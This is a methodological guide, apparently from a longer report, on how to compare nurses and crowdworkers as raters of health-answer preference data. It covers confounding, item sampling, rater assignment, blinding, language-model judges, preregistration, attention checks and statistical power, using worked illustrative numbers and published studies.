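Nurses may spend longer on each item than crowdworkers, and adjusting for that difference can hide a real gap in accuracy. Suppose raters in both pools are right on 85% of the items they read slowly and 65% of those they rush. If the nurses read 75% of items slowly and the crowdworkers 50%, their overall accuracies are 80% and 75%, but an analyst who compares ratings made at the same speed will find no gap.

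Whether adjusting for time gives the right answer depends on why the nurses slow down. If they slow down to check a possible danger they have recognised, the extra time is part of how their expertise affects the ratings, and adjusting for it removes the effect the developer wants to measure. If they slow down because they are better paid, the extra time has nothing to do with nursing. The ratings look the same in both cases. The random pay rise can help, since it shows whether crowdworkers also slow down when they earn 60 dollars an hour.

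Adjusting for how long raters spend reading can also mislead. A crowdworker who reads slowly for 15 dollars an hour may be unusually conscientious, so matching slow crowdworkers with slow nurses may compare the best crowdworkers with ordinary nurses.

It is safer to adjust only for characteristics that were fixed before the rater saw the first item. Even some of those are doubtful. Nurses have a large medical vocabulary before the study starts, but they have it because they are nurses, so adjusting for it could remove part of the difference being studied. Time per item, confidence and dropout are worth reporting for each pool, but they don't belong in the main adjustment.

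### What a group label says about one rater

Even a well-measured gap between two populations may reveal little about any one rater. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. Their data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. Some versions of the model received each rater's age, gender, race and education, while others received only an ID number.

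When the training data included other ratings by the same people, the four characteristics improved the predictions, but each rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the identification number alone. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, the characteristics were almost useless. To find out why, the researchers compared raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters who shared a common one, and found that the large gains were for those with unique combinations. The model had apparently used the characteristics to recognise individuals and had learned very little about groups.

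This is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that men and women rate toxicity differently on average, because a real gap between averages can still be small compared with the differences between individuals. A nursing licence may still be informative, since Orlikowski and colleagues did not study occupations, and nursing bears more directly on health questions than age does on politeness.

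Suppose individual accuracy follows a bell curve in each pool, with averages of 80% for nurses and 75% for crowdworkers and a standard deviation of 6 points. A randomly chosen crowdworker would then be more accurate than a randomly chosen nurse about 28% of the time. If a test could perfectly identify the most accurate third of crowdworkers, they would average about 81.5%, slightly better than the nurses and at a much lower price. A real test would be less reliable, and some people would pass by luck or with a chatbot's help, so the developer would have to check the selected crowdworkers on new items. Still, they may be a better alternative to the nurses than the crowd as a whole.

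## Choosing the items and assigning them to raters

A comparison of two well-matched pools can still be misleading if they rate different questions. Suppose nurses and crowdworkers both pick the safer answer on 90% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. The agency sends its nurses the technical questions, so 60% of their items are hard, compared with 20% of the crowdworkers' items. The nurses then score 75% overall and the crowdworkers 85%, and the developer wrongly concludes that nurses are worse raters.

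### Giving both pools the same items

If both pools rate the same items, hard items affect both equally. Dividing the items between the pools at random would also prevent the agency's mistake, but one pool could still get harder items by chance. No item would have ratings from both pools, so nobody could see which items the pools disagree on.

In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), three groups of chemists scored steps in plans for making complex molecules. Two groups scored all 148 steps and the third scored 95 of them, so step difficulty cannot explain differences between the groups' scores on the shared steps. Some groups still scored more generously than others, so the researchers compared scores within each group instead of comparing the groups' raw averages.

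If crowdworkers can skip items they find hard, their remaining ratings will look better than they should. Both pools of raters should therefore have to answer every item they receive, even if they have to guess.

Shared items matter even more when the ratings train a model, because the mix of items affects what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed this with an existing collection of 64,832 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They kept the pairs that more than one person had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the collection, and one was random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other pairs.

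The set with the natural spread of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. Some pairs split their raters evenly, so their labels are little better than random. The reward models' scores also tracked different qualities. On a separate set of news summaries, the high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' scores for factual consistency but only 0.35 with their scores for coherence. For the model trained on the natural spread, the correlations were 0.35 for consistency and 0.54 for coherence. When the researchers used each reward model to train a small language model, the natural-spread reward model also led to the best summaries, at least as measured by word overlap with reference summaries.

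The random set closely resembled the one with the natural spread, so the study provides little evidence on whether matching the spread is better than random sampling. But all four sets came from one collection of ratings, and the choice of items alone changed the reward model. If nurses had rated the high-agreement pairs and crowdworkers the mixed ones, the developer might have credited the crowdworkers' judgement for the difference.

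### Dividing the items among the raters

Both pools can cover the same items without every rater seeing all of them. Suppose the developer has 600 items and wants ten nurses' ratings of each. (The crowdworkers would follow the same scheme.)

| Scheme (illustrative) | Nurses | Work for each nurse | Overlap between nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every nurse rates every item | 10 | 600 items, 30 hours | Any two nurses share all 600 items |
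| Each nurse rates a random subset | 100 | 60 items, 3 hours | Any two nurses share about 6 items |
| Ten nurses rate each fixed batch of 60 | 100 | 60 items, 3 hours | Two nurses share 60 items or none |

The 6,000 ratings cost 22,500 dollars under every scheme, but larger pools cost more to prepare. If each nurse needs half an hour of paid practice, preparing 100 nurses costs 3,375 dollars more than preparing ten.

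Having every rater see every item makes it easiest to tell a weak rater from a hard item, but the results depend on only ten nurses, and each has a lot of work to do. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared demographic groups this way, asking 123 people to rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. At the median time of two minutes per conversation, the whole set takes nearly 12 hours. The researchers later removed 19 people for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers.

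Giving each person a subset of the items reduces fatigue only if the subset is small. In a companion dataset of 990 conversations, each person rated a subset, and only 13 of 173 people were removed. This doesn't show that rating everything tires people out, because these 173 people rated about 417 conversations each on average, more than the 350 in the other dataset.

Researchers in other fields use random subsets for this reason. *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research* (Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty, 2023) describes them as a possible remedy when each rater would otherwise face several hundred or thousands of responses. In simulations for *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022), estimates stayed reliable even when each rater missed a substantial share of the items. Any two nurses in the imaginary study share only a few items,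 but these overlaps connect the whole pool, so a statistical model can still separate differences between raters from differences between items. The main drawback is that each nurse's consistency is harder to measure, because that takes about 20 repeated items per person. Three repeats each would still give 300 across the pool, enough for a useful estimate of average consistency.

Fixed batches are simple to run on a crowd platform, but if the ten nurses on one batch do badly, the developer can't tell whether the nurses were weak or the items were hard. This has little effect on the pool's overall average, since all 100 nurses count equally. But batches should mix topics, because the problem becomes serious if each batch covers only one. A few weak nurses could then make the whole profession look bad at, say, childhood fevers.

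The analysis must also account for who rated what. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used data in which the same people had rated every social media comment in a batch of 20. They simulated studies comparing a good model with a copy that had 30% of its responses randomly altered. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but when it kept the batches together, 1,000 were too few and 2,500 were enough. Ignoring the batches can therefore make a study look far more conclusive than it is. This doesn't mean that batches need five times as many ratings as random subsets, because both simulations used the same data.

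Overlapping batches are a useful compromise. In one of two translation datasets collected for *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), seven translators rated seven batches in rotation. Translators A, B and C rated the first, B, C and D the second, and so on. Each translator shared items with several others, which linked the batches.

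Riley and colleagues also found that a ranking of translation systems was more likely to hold up in a repeat study if the same rater scored every system's translation of a given text. In the English–German data, this roughly doubled the chance. So if judges score the trained policies' answers one at a time, the same judge should score both policies' answers to a given question.

They also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, although their English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of it. Equal shares are still better for comparing populations. If three fast nurses supply half the ratings, the results may be stable but reflect those three more than nurses in general. The imaginary developer gives every rater in both pools a random subset of 60 items.

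### Ordinary items and contested ones

The simplest way to choose items is to draw them at random from users' questions. The average gap between the pools then estimates the gap in real use. But suppose only 10% of questions are contested, meaning that sensible people often disagree about which answer is safer. A random sample of 600 would include about 60 of these, too few to study closely. The developer could instead oversample them, choosing 300 contested items and 300 others.

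| Items (illustrative) | Share of real use | Share of sample | Nurses' lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 10% | 50% | 12 points |
| Other | 90% | 50% | 1 point |

The raw average lead in this sample is (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 points. Weighting each kind of item by its share of real use gives a much smaller figure:

$$0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.1$$

Each contested item counts as 0.2 of an item (0.1/0.5) and each other item as 1.8 (0.9/0.5). The correction could change the decision because, with enough data and thresholds of 5 and 3 points, the developer would choose the nurses based on the raw figure but the crowd platform based on the weighted one.

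Oversampling contested items estimates the gap on those items more precisely but the overall gap less precisely. If the gap varies as much among contested items as among the rest, the 600 weighted items estimate the overall gap about as precisely as 366 randomly chosen items would.

The weights depend on an accurate estimate of how common contested questions are. If contested questions made up 20% of real use, the nurses' lead would be 3.2 points. The developer should classify a random sample of user questions, using a rule that doesn't depend on the ratings in the main study. One option is to have a few separate raters judge each item in advance and call it contested if they disagree. If the developer chose items because nurses beat crowdworkers on them in a pilot, then counted those pilot ratings in the result, that would bias the result in the nurses' favor.

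Weighting can't make up for kinds of questions missing from the sample. The conversations in DICES came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers aimed for about half unsafe and half safe. Safety experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations, mostly because the experts saw a danger that the crowd did not. Reweighting these conversations can't show how often the two groups would disagree about ordinary ones.

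Frequency may also be the wrong basis for the weights. If a mistake on a contested item did ten times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, weighting by harm would put the nurses' lead at 6.8 points. Either choice is defensible, but the developer has to make it before seeing the ratings. The imaginary study should weight by frequency because its claim is about the questions the public sends.

The two gaps may be more useful than any average of them. At 60 dollars per wrong label, the nurses' 12-point lead on contested questions saves 7.20 dollars per rating, well above their extra cost of 3 dollars. Their 1-point lead on the other questions saves only 0.60 dollars. If the developer can recognise contested questions in advance, it should hire nurses for those and crowdworkers for the rest.

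Statisticians call it an item-by-population interaction when the gap between populations changes from item to item like this. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) recommends choosing items by a documented, stratified procedure and plotting each item's result against the variation expected by chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that such plots can reveal confounds. For example, a plot would show whether the nurses' 12-point lead came entirely from a few questions about paracetamol doses.

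### Choosing the answers and the test questions

Each item also needs two answers, and both should come from the model the developer plans to train, because the source of the answers affects how hard they are to compare. Gooding and Mansoor note that researchers in the project that collected the Reddit data agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a simpler model's summary with one written by a person. If the health study paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, nurses and crowdworkers might both score close to 100%, hiding a gap that would appear if both answers came from the strong model.

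Those are also the answers the reward model will score during training. Old preference datasets are a poor substitute. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out that a dataset should be less informative for a model that has already trained on it. The developer should generate several new answers to each question and pair them by a fixed rule, because someone choosing pairs by hand might favour the kinds of mistake that nurses notice.

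The questions used to test the trained models must not appear in the training data. A reward model can memorise its training items, so testing it on them would partly measure its memory of its own pool's choices. The developer should split the questions before collecting any ratings and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split, such as two parents' differently worded questions about the same kind of fever. The test questions should be a random sample of real use, or be weighted to match one, even if the training items oversample contested questions. Items used only to measure the raters' accuracy can go into the training data, since training a model on them doesn't affect that measurement.

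### Three rater pools and 25,500 comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used shared items to study whether people's identities affect which online comments they consider toxic. They defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. An outside company recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Nobody belonged to more than one pool.

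Everyone took the same 50-question screening test and needed at least 75% to pass. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups so that the researchers would not impose their own answers on the cases they wanted to study. Pass rates may still have differed between the three populations.

The researchers chose 25,500 comments from about two million posted on news sites. One third of those chosen mentioned African Americans, one third mentioned LGBTQ people, and one third mentioned neither. To protect the raters, the researchers let at most 30% of the sample be comments that an automatic detector had flagged as likely to be toxic. Five people from each pool rated every comment, giving 382,500 sets of ratings.

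On average, the pools differed very little. The control pool's odds of giving a toxic rating (the probability of giving one divided by the probability of not giving one) were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.986 times the African American pool's. Only the first difference was statistically significant. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 19.3% toxic. The differences were larger for threats, with ratios of 0.820 and 0.714, respectively. All these estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the same people rated many comments and the regression apparently did not fit a separate term for each rater.

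The similar averages hid disagreements in both directions. All the control raters, but none of the African American raters, rated as toxic a sarcastic remark about who gets labelled a terrorist. The reverse happened with a comment pointing out that a killer was black and the victims were white. Each specialised pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages were identical.

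The researchers chose the sample so that two thirds of the comments mentioned an identity, so 71% is only slightly above the share in the whole sample. Averages of five ratings also differ by chance. If ratings of each comment had a standard deviation of one point and the pools did not differ, about 11% of comments would still show a gap of at least one point. Comments about identity may also divide people more, whichever pool they belong to. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect between similar people.

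Goyal and colleagues then trained one toxicity detector on each pool's ratings. They compared these three detectors with Perspective, an existing detector trained on far more data. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one.

| Detector | Synthetic comments | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
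| Trained on the LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on the African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

Of the three pools' detectors, the LGBTQ pool's scored highest on the first two tests and lowest on the third. All three, including the control pool's, beat Perspective on HateCheck, so the raters' identities can't explain that result. The specialised pools did not label the test data. Each pool had only one detector, so the study can't show how much the scores would change with new raters or another training run.

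Later studies fill some of these gaps. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collected expert ratings of 50 comments selected by level of disagreement, including 20 from Goyal and colleagues' data. This adds expert opinions on contested comments, but the sample is too small and selective to estimate how often experts differ from other raters in general. In DICES, every rater saw every conversation, which makes it much easier to separate differences between groups from differences between individuals.

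In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight identity groups. Three members of the group that a post was about and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people, but the reverse was true for posts about Asian people.

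The researchers trained the same language model separately on each set of labels. Its accuracy was 75.2% with members' labels, 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. The test used members' labels as the correct answers, which is right if the aim is to detect what members of a group find toxic, but it favoured the model trained on members' labels. Even with that advantage, that model classified only about 19 more of the 669 test posts correctly than the model trained on outsiders' labels, and about two more than the model trained on the combined labels.

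## Blinding, and fixing the rules in advance

Even with comparable pools and shared items, people's expectations can bias the result. Physicians who expect nurses' ratings to produce a safer model may see fewer dangers in that model's answers. Blinding reduces this risk by hiding information that could change how people rate, train, judge or analyse. The developer also needs to fix the rules in advance, because someone who has already seen the data can often find an analysis that favours the pool they hoped would win.

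| Who | How knowledge could bias the result | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Nurses who know they are competing with crowdworkers may take extra care | Give both pools the same neutral description of the study |
| Support staff | They may answer nurses' questions more fully | Put all questions in one queue without names, and send every answer to both pools |
| Engineers | They may keep tuning the models they expect to win | Call the datasets K and M, and train on both with one fixed script |
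| Judges of the final models | They may excuse faults in answers from the model they favour | Hide which policy wrote each answer, and shuffle the left-right order for every question |
| Analysts | They may choose the exclusions or tests that widen the gap | Have them write the code on data with shuffled pool labels, then run it once on the real ones |

Someone with none of these jobs should keep the key to the codes. Engineers can sometimes identify the datasets without it. If the developer spends the same amount on each pool, for example, one dataset might have 800 ratings and the other 4,000, so the engineers will know which is which. In that case, the fixed script protects the comparison better than the code names do.

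### What the raters know

The developer can truthfully tell both pools that they will compare answers to health questions, and explain the full purpose afterwards. Nurses will know they were hired as nurses, because the agency checks their licences. But they don't need to know that crowdworkers are rating the same items or that a contract depends on the result. Neither pool should know which model wrote the answers, since beliefs about a model can change raters' choices.

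Raters who learn the hypothesis may distort results less than researchers often fear. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some participants what the study predicted. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected larger gifts, 57% later said the study predicted generosity, compared with 14% of the control group. Yet they gave an average of 35 cents, against 32 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. From three experiments with 2,252 people, the team concluded that the effects of knowing the prediction are typically smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* covers 52 studies and reports an average effect of 0.21,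 with a lot of variation.

If accuracy varies between nurses with a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 1.2 points. That could push a 4-point lead past the developer's threshold, though it couldn't create a 5-point lead. The effect could be larger here, because nurses who hope for a contract have more to gain than people in a psychology experiment. Crowdworkers who learn they are the cheap alternative might try harder or leave. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites evidence that patients who know they are in the control group drop out more often, and warns that no analysis can reliably correct such biases afterwards.

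After the last item, the developer can ask raters what they think the study is about, first in their own words and then with narrower questions. In *Sonic Sleight of Hand*, a series of experiments on how sound affects people's perception of a robot's movements, two researchers independently scored such guesses without seeing the participants' other responses. *A fragile effect*, a study of how people make decisions about money, also checked whether people who guessed the prediction had behaved as predicted. Of 82 participants, 15% guessed it, and 12% both guessed it and behaved that way, too few to explain the overall result.

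Raters' guesses about the study's purpose are harder to interpret when one pool guesses correctly more often than the other. Suppose 40 of the 100 nurses guess the purpose and score 83%, while the other 60 score 78%. Knowing the purpose may have made the 40 more careful, or attentive people may be better at both guessing and rating. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of subtitle errors, excluded the 17 of its 250 participants who guessed its purpose. Doing the same here would lower the nurses' average from 80% to 78%, perhaps by removing the most accurate raters. A better test is to tell a random half of each pool the purpose in a pilot and compare their accuracy with the other half's.

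### Hiding which policy wrote an answer

Medical research offers better evidence for blinding the people who judge outcomes than for blinding anyone else. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies covering 83 trials, each evaluated by both blinded and unblinded assessors. The unblinded assessors made treatments look better, with odds ratios 0.86 times those of the blinded assessors. If two policies both gave harmful answers 6% of the time, a bias of that size would lead unblinded physicians to report about 5.2% for the policy they favoured.

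The bias depends on how much judgement the outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, which would turn 6% into 3.9%, but almost no bias in an analysis that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Judging whether advice to a worried parent is harmful is often subjective. For analysts, Pitre and colleagues found only one study with data on blinding statisticians, which suggested no effect but was very uncertain. Still, hiding the labels from analysts takes almost no effort.

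In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers from four AI systems. To blind the physicians, a custom website hid the systems' names, gave both answers the same formatting and shuffled their order. Because citations might have revealed which system wrote an answer, a random two thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the main analysis used their ratings. The statistician also worked with coded names for the systems.

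A weakness remained because OpenEvidence, the company whose system won, had collected the data, and about half the physicians had accounts with it and might have recognised its system's style. The system's lead was smaller among physicians without accounts but did not disappear.

The developer's policies may also have recognisable styles. If the crowdworkers' policy writes longer, warmer answers, the developer can standardise the formatting, but shortening the answers would change what the physicians are supposed to judge. At the end, the developer can ask the physicians to guess which policy wrote each answer. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked, but if they are right on 62% of 200 guesses, they probably had some clue. That clue may just be the quality of the answers, because physicians who expect nurses' ratings to work better will credit the safer answers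 to the nurses' policy, so the developer should also ask for the reason behind each guess.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, and it is blind to which policy wrote each one unless the text reveals it. Its judgments also often agree with those of experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports agreement rates from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. But in 13 of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), no human expert took part in validating the judge.

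A language model judge can favour its own answers even when names are hidden. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinicians' questions and then rank all eight answers to each question. With the names hidden, the models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them. Showing the names weakened this preference slightly. The developer should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than the policies. A judge from the same family could favour whichever policy had changed less in training, although self-preference might cancel out because both policies come from the same starting model.

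In a comparison of rater populations, the bigger worry is that the judge shares one population's tastes. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two language models agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on three of four summary qualities. A judge like that might favour the nurses' policy. But language models can be more lenient than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. One model erred towards leniency 16 times and towards strictness once.

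Telling the judge to think like a nurse may not help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 models rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. Without further instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of actual Black raters. The study did not test occupations, but it shows that a persona can make a judge's ratings less like those of the group it names.

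Style can also sway a judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five language models almost always preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Two people who compared the same 30 pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time. Reading a judge's explanations may not reveal this kind of bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers planted irrelevant cues, and the models mentioned them in only about 10% of explanations on a factual dataset and 2% on an open-ended one.

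Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. Feng and colleagues had three language models judge the same pairs as their physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. The rank correlation between the combined panel's rankings and the physicians' averaged −0.067.

#### Checking a judge against both populations

The developer can test a judge before using it:

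1. Collect 300 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a pilot version of each policy.
2. Have new nurses and new crowdworkers choose the safer answer in each pair, and take the majority in each group.
3. Get reference labels from the physicians.
4. Show the judge each pair in both orders, with the same instruction the people received.
5. Compare the judge with each group separately, especially on the pairs that divide the groups.

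Suppose the nurses and crowdworkers agree on 240 of 300 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 216 of these. On the other 60, it sides with the nurses 45 times. It then agrees with the nurses on 87% of all pairs and with the crowdworkers on 77%. Both rates look respectable, and the gap may exist because the nurses are right more often. The physicians' labels can show whether that explains it.

| The 60 disputed pairs (illustrative) | Judge sides with nurses | Judge sides with crowdworkers |
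|---|---|---|
| Physicians side with nurses (30 pairs) | 28 | 2 |
| Physicians side with crowdworkers (30 pairs) | 17 | 13 |

The judge agrees with the nurses on more than half of the pairs where the physicians think the nurses are wrong, so its verdicts seem to reflect the nurses' tastes as well as their knowledge. The developer should also count how often the judge wrongly prefers each policy's answers. If those errors mostly favour one policy, the developer needs a different judge. Even if a judge passes this check, it should only supplement the physicians, whose verdict decides the safety claim.

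### What to register

Preregistration means recording the plan with a time stamp before collecting the data. It is common in medicine and psychology, but van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, found only four papers in the main archive of language technology research that mentioned it. A company can keep its registration private until the study is over.

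| What to register | The imaginary developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The difference between the pools in the accuracy of single ratings, judged against the physicians' labels |
| Exclusions | None in the main analysis. A second analysis drops raters who fail the attention check |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the planned number of raters in each pool has finished, and do not look at accuracy before then |
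| Aggregation | Each rating counts once in the accuracy test and once in training, with no majority votes |
| Training recipe | The starting model, algorithm, settings, number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint |
| Judges | The physicians' instructions, and the exact version and prompt of any language model |

Without a stopping rule, the developer could keep collecting ratings until the result looks good. Suppose the pools are equally accurate, and the developer runs a test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%.

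Which pool of raters comes out ahead can depend on how their judgments are aggregated. In the earlier example of shared errors, one nurse beat one crowdworker but lost to a majority vote of five crowdworkers, so a developer who chose between these comparisons after seeing the data could favor either pool.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept changes to the plan as long as the final report lists and explains them. They concede that a registration can leave gaps and cannot stop a dishonest researcher from registering several plans. The developer can still explore the data, but should treat any unexpected finding as an idea to test on new ratings.

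### When an attention check changes the comparison

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it should get right. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, created attention checks by scrambling most of the words in one of two translations. Raters who judged the scrambled translation at least as good as the other had probably not read both. The same method would work on health answers, and it tests reading rather than medical knowledge.

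Suppose 10% of the nurses and 30% of the crowdworkers fail such a check.

| Illustrative | Nurses | Crowdworkers | Nurses' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 people, 80% accurate | 100 people, 75% accurate | 5 points |
| Failed the check | 10 people, 75.5% | 30 people, 68% | 7.5 points |
| Passed the check | 90 people, 80.5% | 70 people, 78% | 2.5 points |

Dropping the raters who failed halves the nurses' lead, because the comparison is now between nearly all the nurses and the more attentive 70% of the crowdworkers. With enough data, this could change the decision, since the developer stays with the crowd platform if the lead is clearly below 3 points.

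Those 70 people may differ from the original 100 in other ways. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* reports that inattention is more common among young and less educated people. If half the original crowdworkers have degrees, but only 10 of the 30 who fail do, removing those 30 raises the share with degrees from 50% to 57%. Whether someone passes can also depend partly on their device. The polling company YouGov found that removing a line break from an attention check significantly raised the pass rate on small screens. However, keeping careless raters can also distort the results.

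The developer's claim counts every rating delivered, so the 5-point lead is the main result. The 2.5-point lead is what the developer can expect if it adopts the check permanently. If it still pays the people it drops, each usable crowd rating would cost 1.07 dollars instead of 0.75, and each usable nurse rating 4.17 instead of 3.75. The developer should report both leads and the number of people who failed in each pool. It should do the same for raters it drops for speed, suspected AI use or inconsistency. If it replaces them, as Läubli and colleagues did with one rater, it should report that too, because replacements can hide a high failure rate.

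*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports its main results under three exclusion rules, with samples of 156 to 165 people. Two results are missing under the strictest rule because the anonymised data did not include scores from an automatic bot check. The developer should therefore keep every flag in the data, even for raters it does not plan to exclude.

### More than one outcome

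The developer will probably compare the pools on consistency, agreement and speed as well as accuracy. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Naming accuracy as the primary outcome in advance prevents the developer from judging the nurses better on whichever measure happens to favour them.

If a win on any of the four tests would count, the results need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first passes because it is below 0.0125, but the second fails because it is above 0.0167. Only one result is significant after the correction, although three are below 0.05.

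A single joint test can sometimes replace several separate ones. Ansari and colleagues used Holm's method when they tested their eight judges separately. To check whether self-preference changed with conversation length, they instead tested all the changes together and found no clear difference.

The developer's buying plan doesn't need this correction, because the nurses get the contract only if they win at every stage, so one lucky result isn't enough.

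## How many raters and how many items

The developer still has to choose the planned number of raters that its stopping rule refers to. Suppose it hires three nurses and three crowdworkers, and all six rate the same 2,000 items. The resulting 12,000 ratings come from only six people, so they are weak evidence of how nurses and crowdworkers differ in general. If one of the nurses happens to be careless, a third of the nurses' ratings are careless, and adding another 2,000 items would only measure that nurse's carelessness more precisely.

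Treating the 12,000 ratings as independent would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the gap in accuracy. If accuracy varies between the raters in each population with a standard deviation of 8 points, the correct margin is about plus or minus 18 points.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of text summaries and found that only 26 fully described who rated what. Without that description, the number of raters can be unclear. As they point out, 100 summaries with three ratings each could be the work of three people or of 300.

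### Where the error comes from

Score each rating 1 if it matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't. Besides the average accuracy of nurses, a nurse's score on an item depends on how good that nurse is, how hard the item is for everyone, whether it suits nurses better than crowdworkers, and a remainder that includes lapses of attention. Suppose each pool has *R* raters, each rater scores *m* items, and the study has *N* items, with each item getting equally many ratings from both pools. The measured gap is the nurses' average minus the crowdworkers' average, and each source of variation affects it differently:

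- General difficulty cancels out, because both pools rate the same items.
- The average ability of *R* nurses differs by chance from that of all nurses, with a variance of σ²ᵣ/*R*, where σ²ᵣ is the rater variance. The same happens in the other pool, so this term counts twice.
- The gap between the populations varies from item to item, with a variance of σ²g. Averaging over *N* items leaves σ²g/*N*. This counts once, because it is already a difference between the pools.
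- The remainder has a variance of σ²ₑ per rating. Each pool averages it over *R* × *m* ratings, and again there are two pools.

Adding these together gives the variance of the measured gap:

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{Rm}$$

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for psychology experiments in which each participant is in one of two conditions and responds to every item. Here the condition is whether the rater is a nurse or a crowdworker.

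Collecting more ratings from the same people reduces only the last term, and adding items reduces only the middle term. Adding raters reduces both the first and last terms.

### A worked example

Suppose the true gap is 5 points and the study has 300 items. The rater variance is 0.0064, which is a standard deviation of 8 points, a more cautious figure than the 6 points assumed earlier. The variance of the per-item gap is 0.0225, a standard deviation of 15 points, so on about two thirds of items the nurses' lead lies between −10 and 20 points. The residual variance is 0.2. (This is slightly too high, since a right-or-wrong score has a total variance of 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.19 at 75%, but the results change little with a lower figure.)

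With 30 raters per pool and 50 items each, the variance is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.0064}{30} + \frac{0.0225}{300} + \frac{2 \times 0.2}{30 \times 50} = 0.000427 + 0.000075 + 0.000267 \approx 0.00077$$

Its square root, the standard error, is 2.8 points. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 5.4 points. The true gap is 5 points, so the study's power, the probability of detecting the gap, is about 44%.

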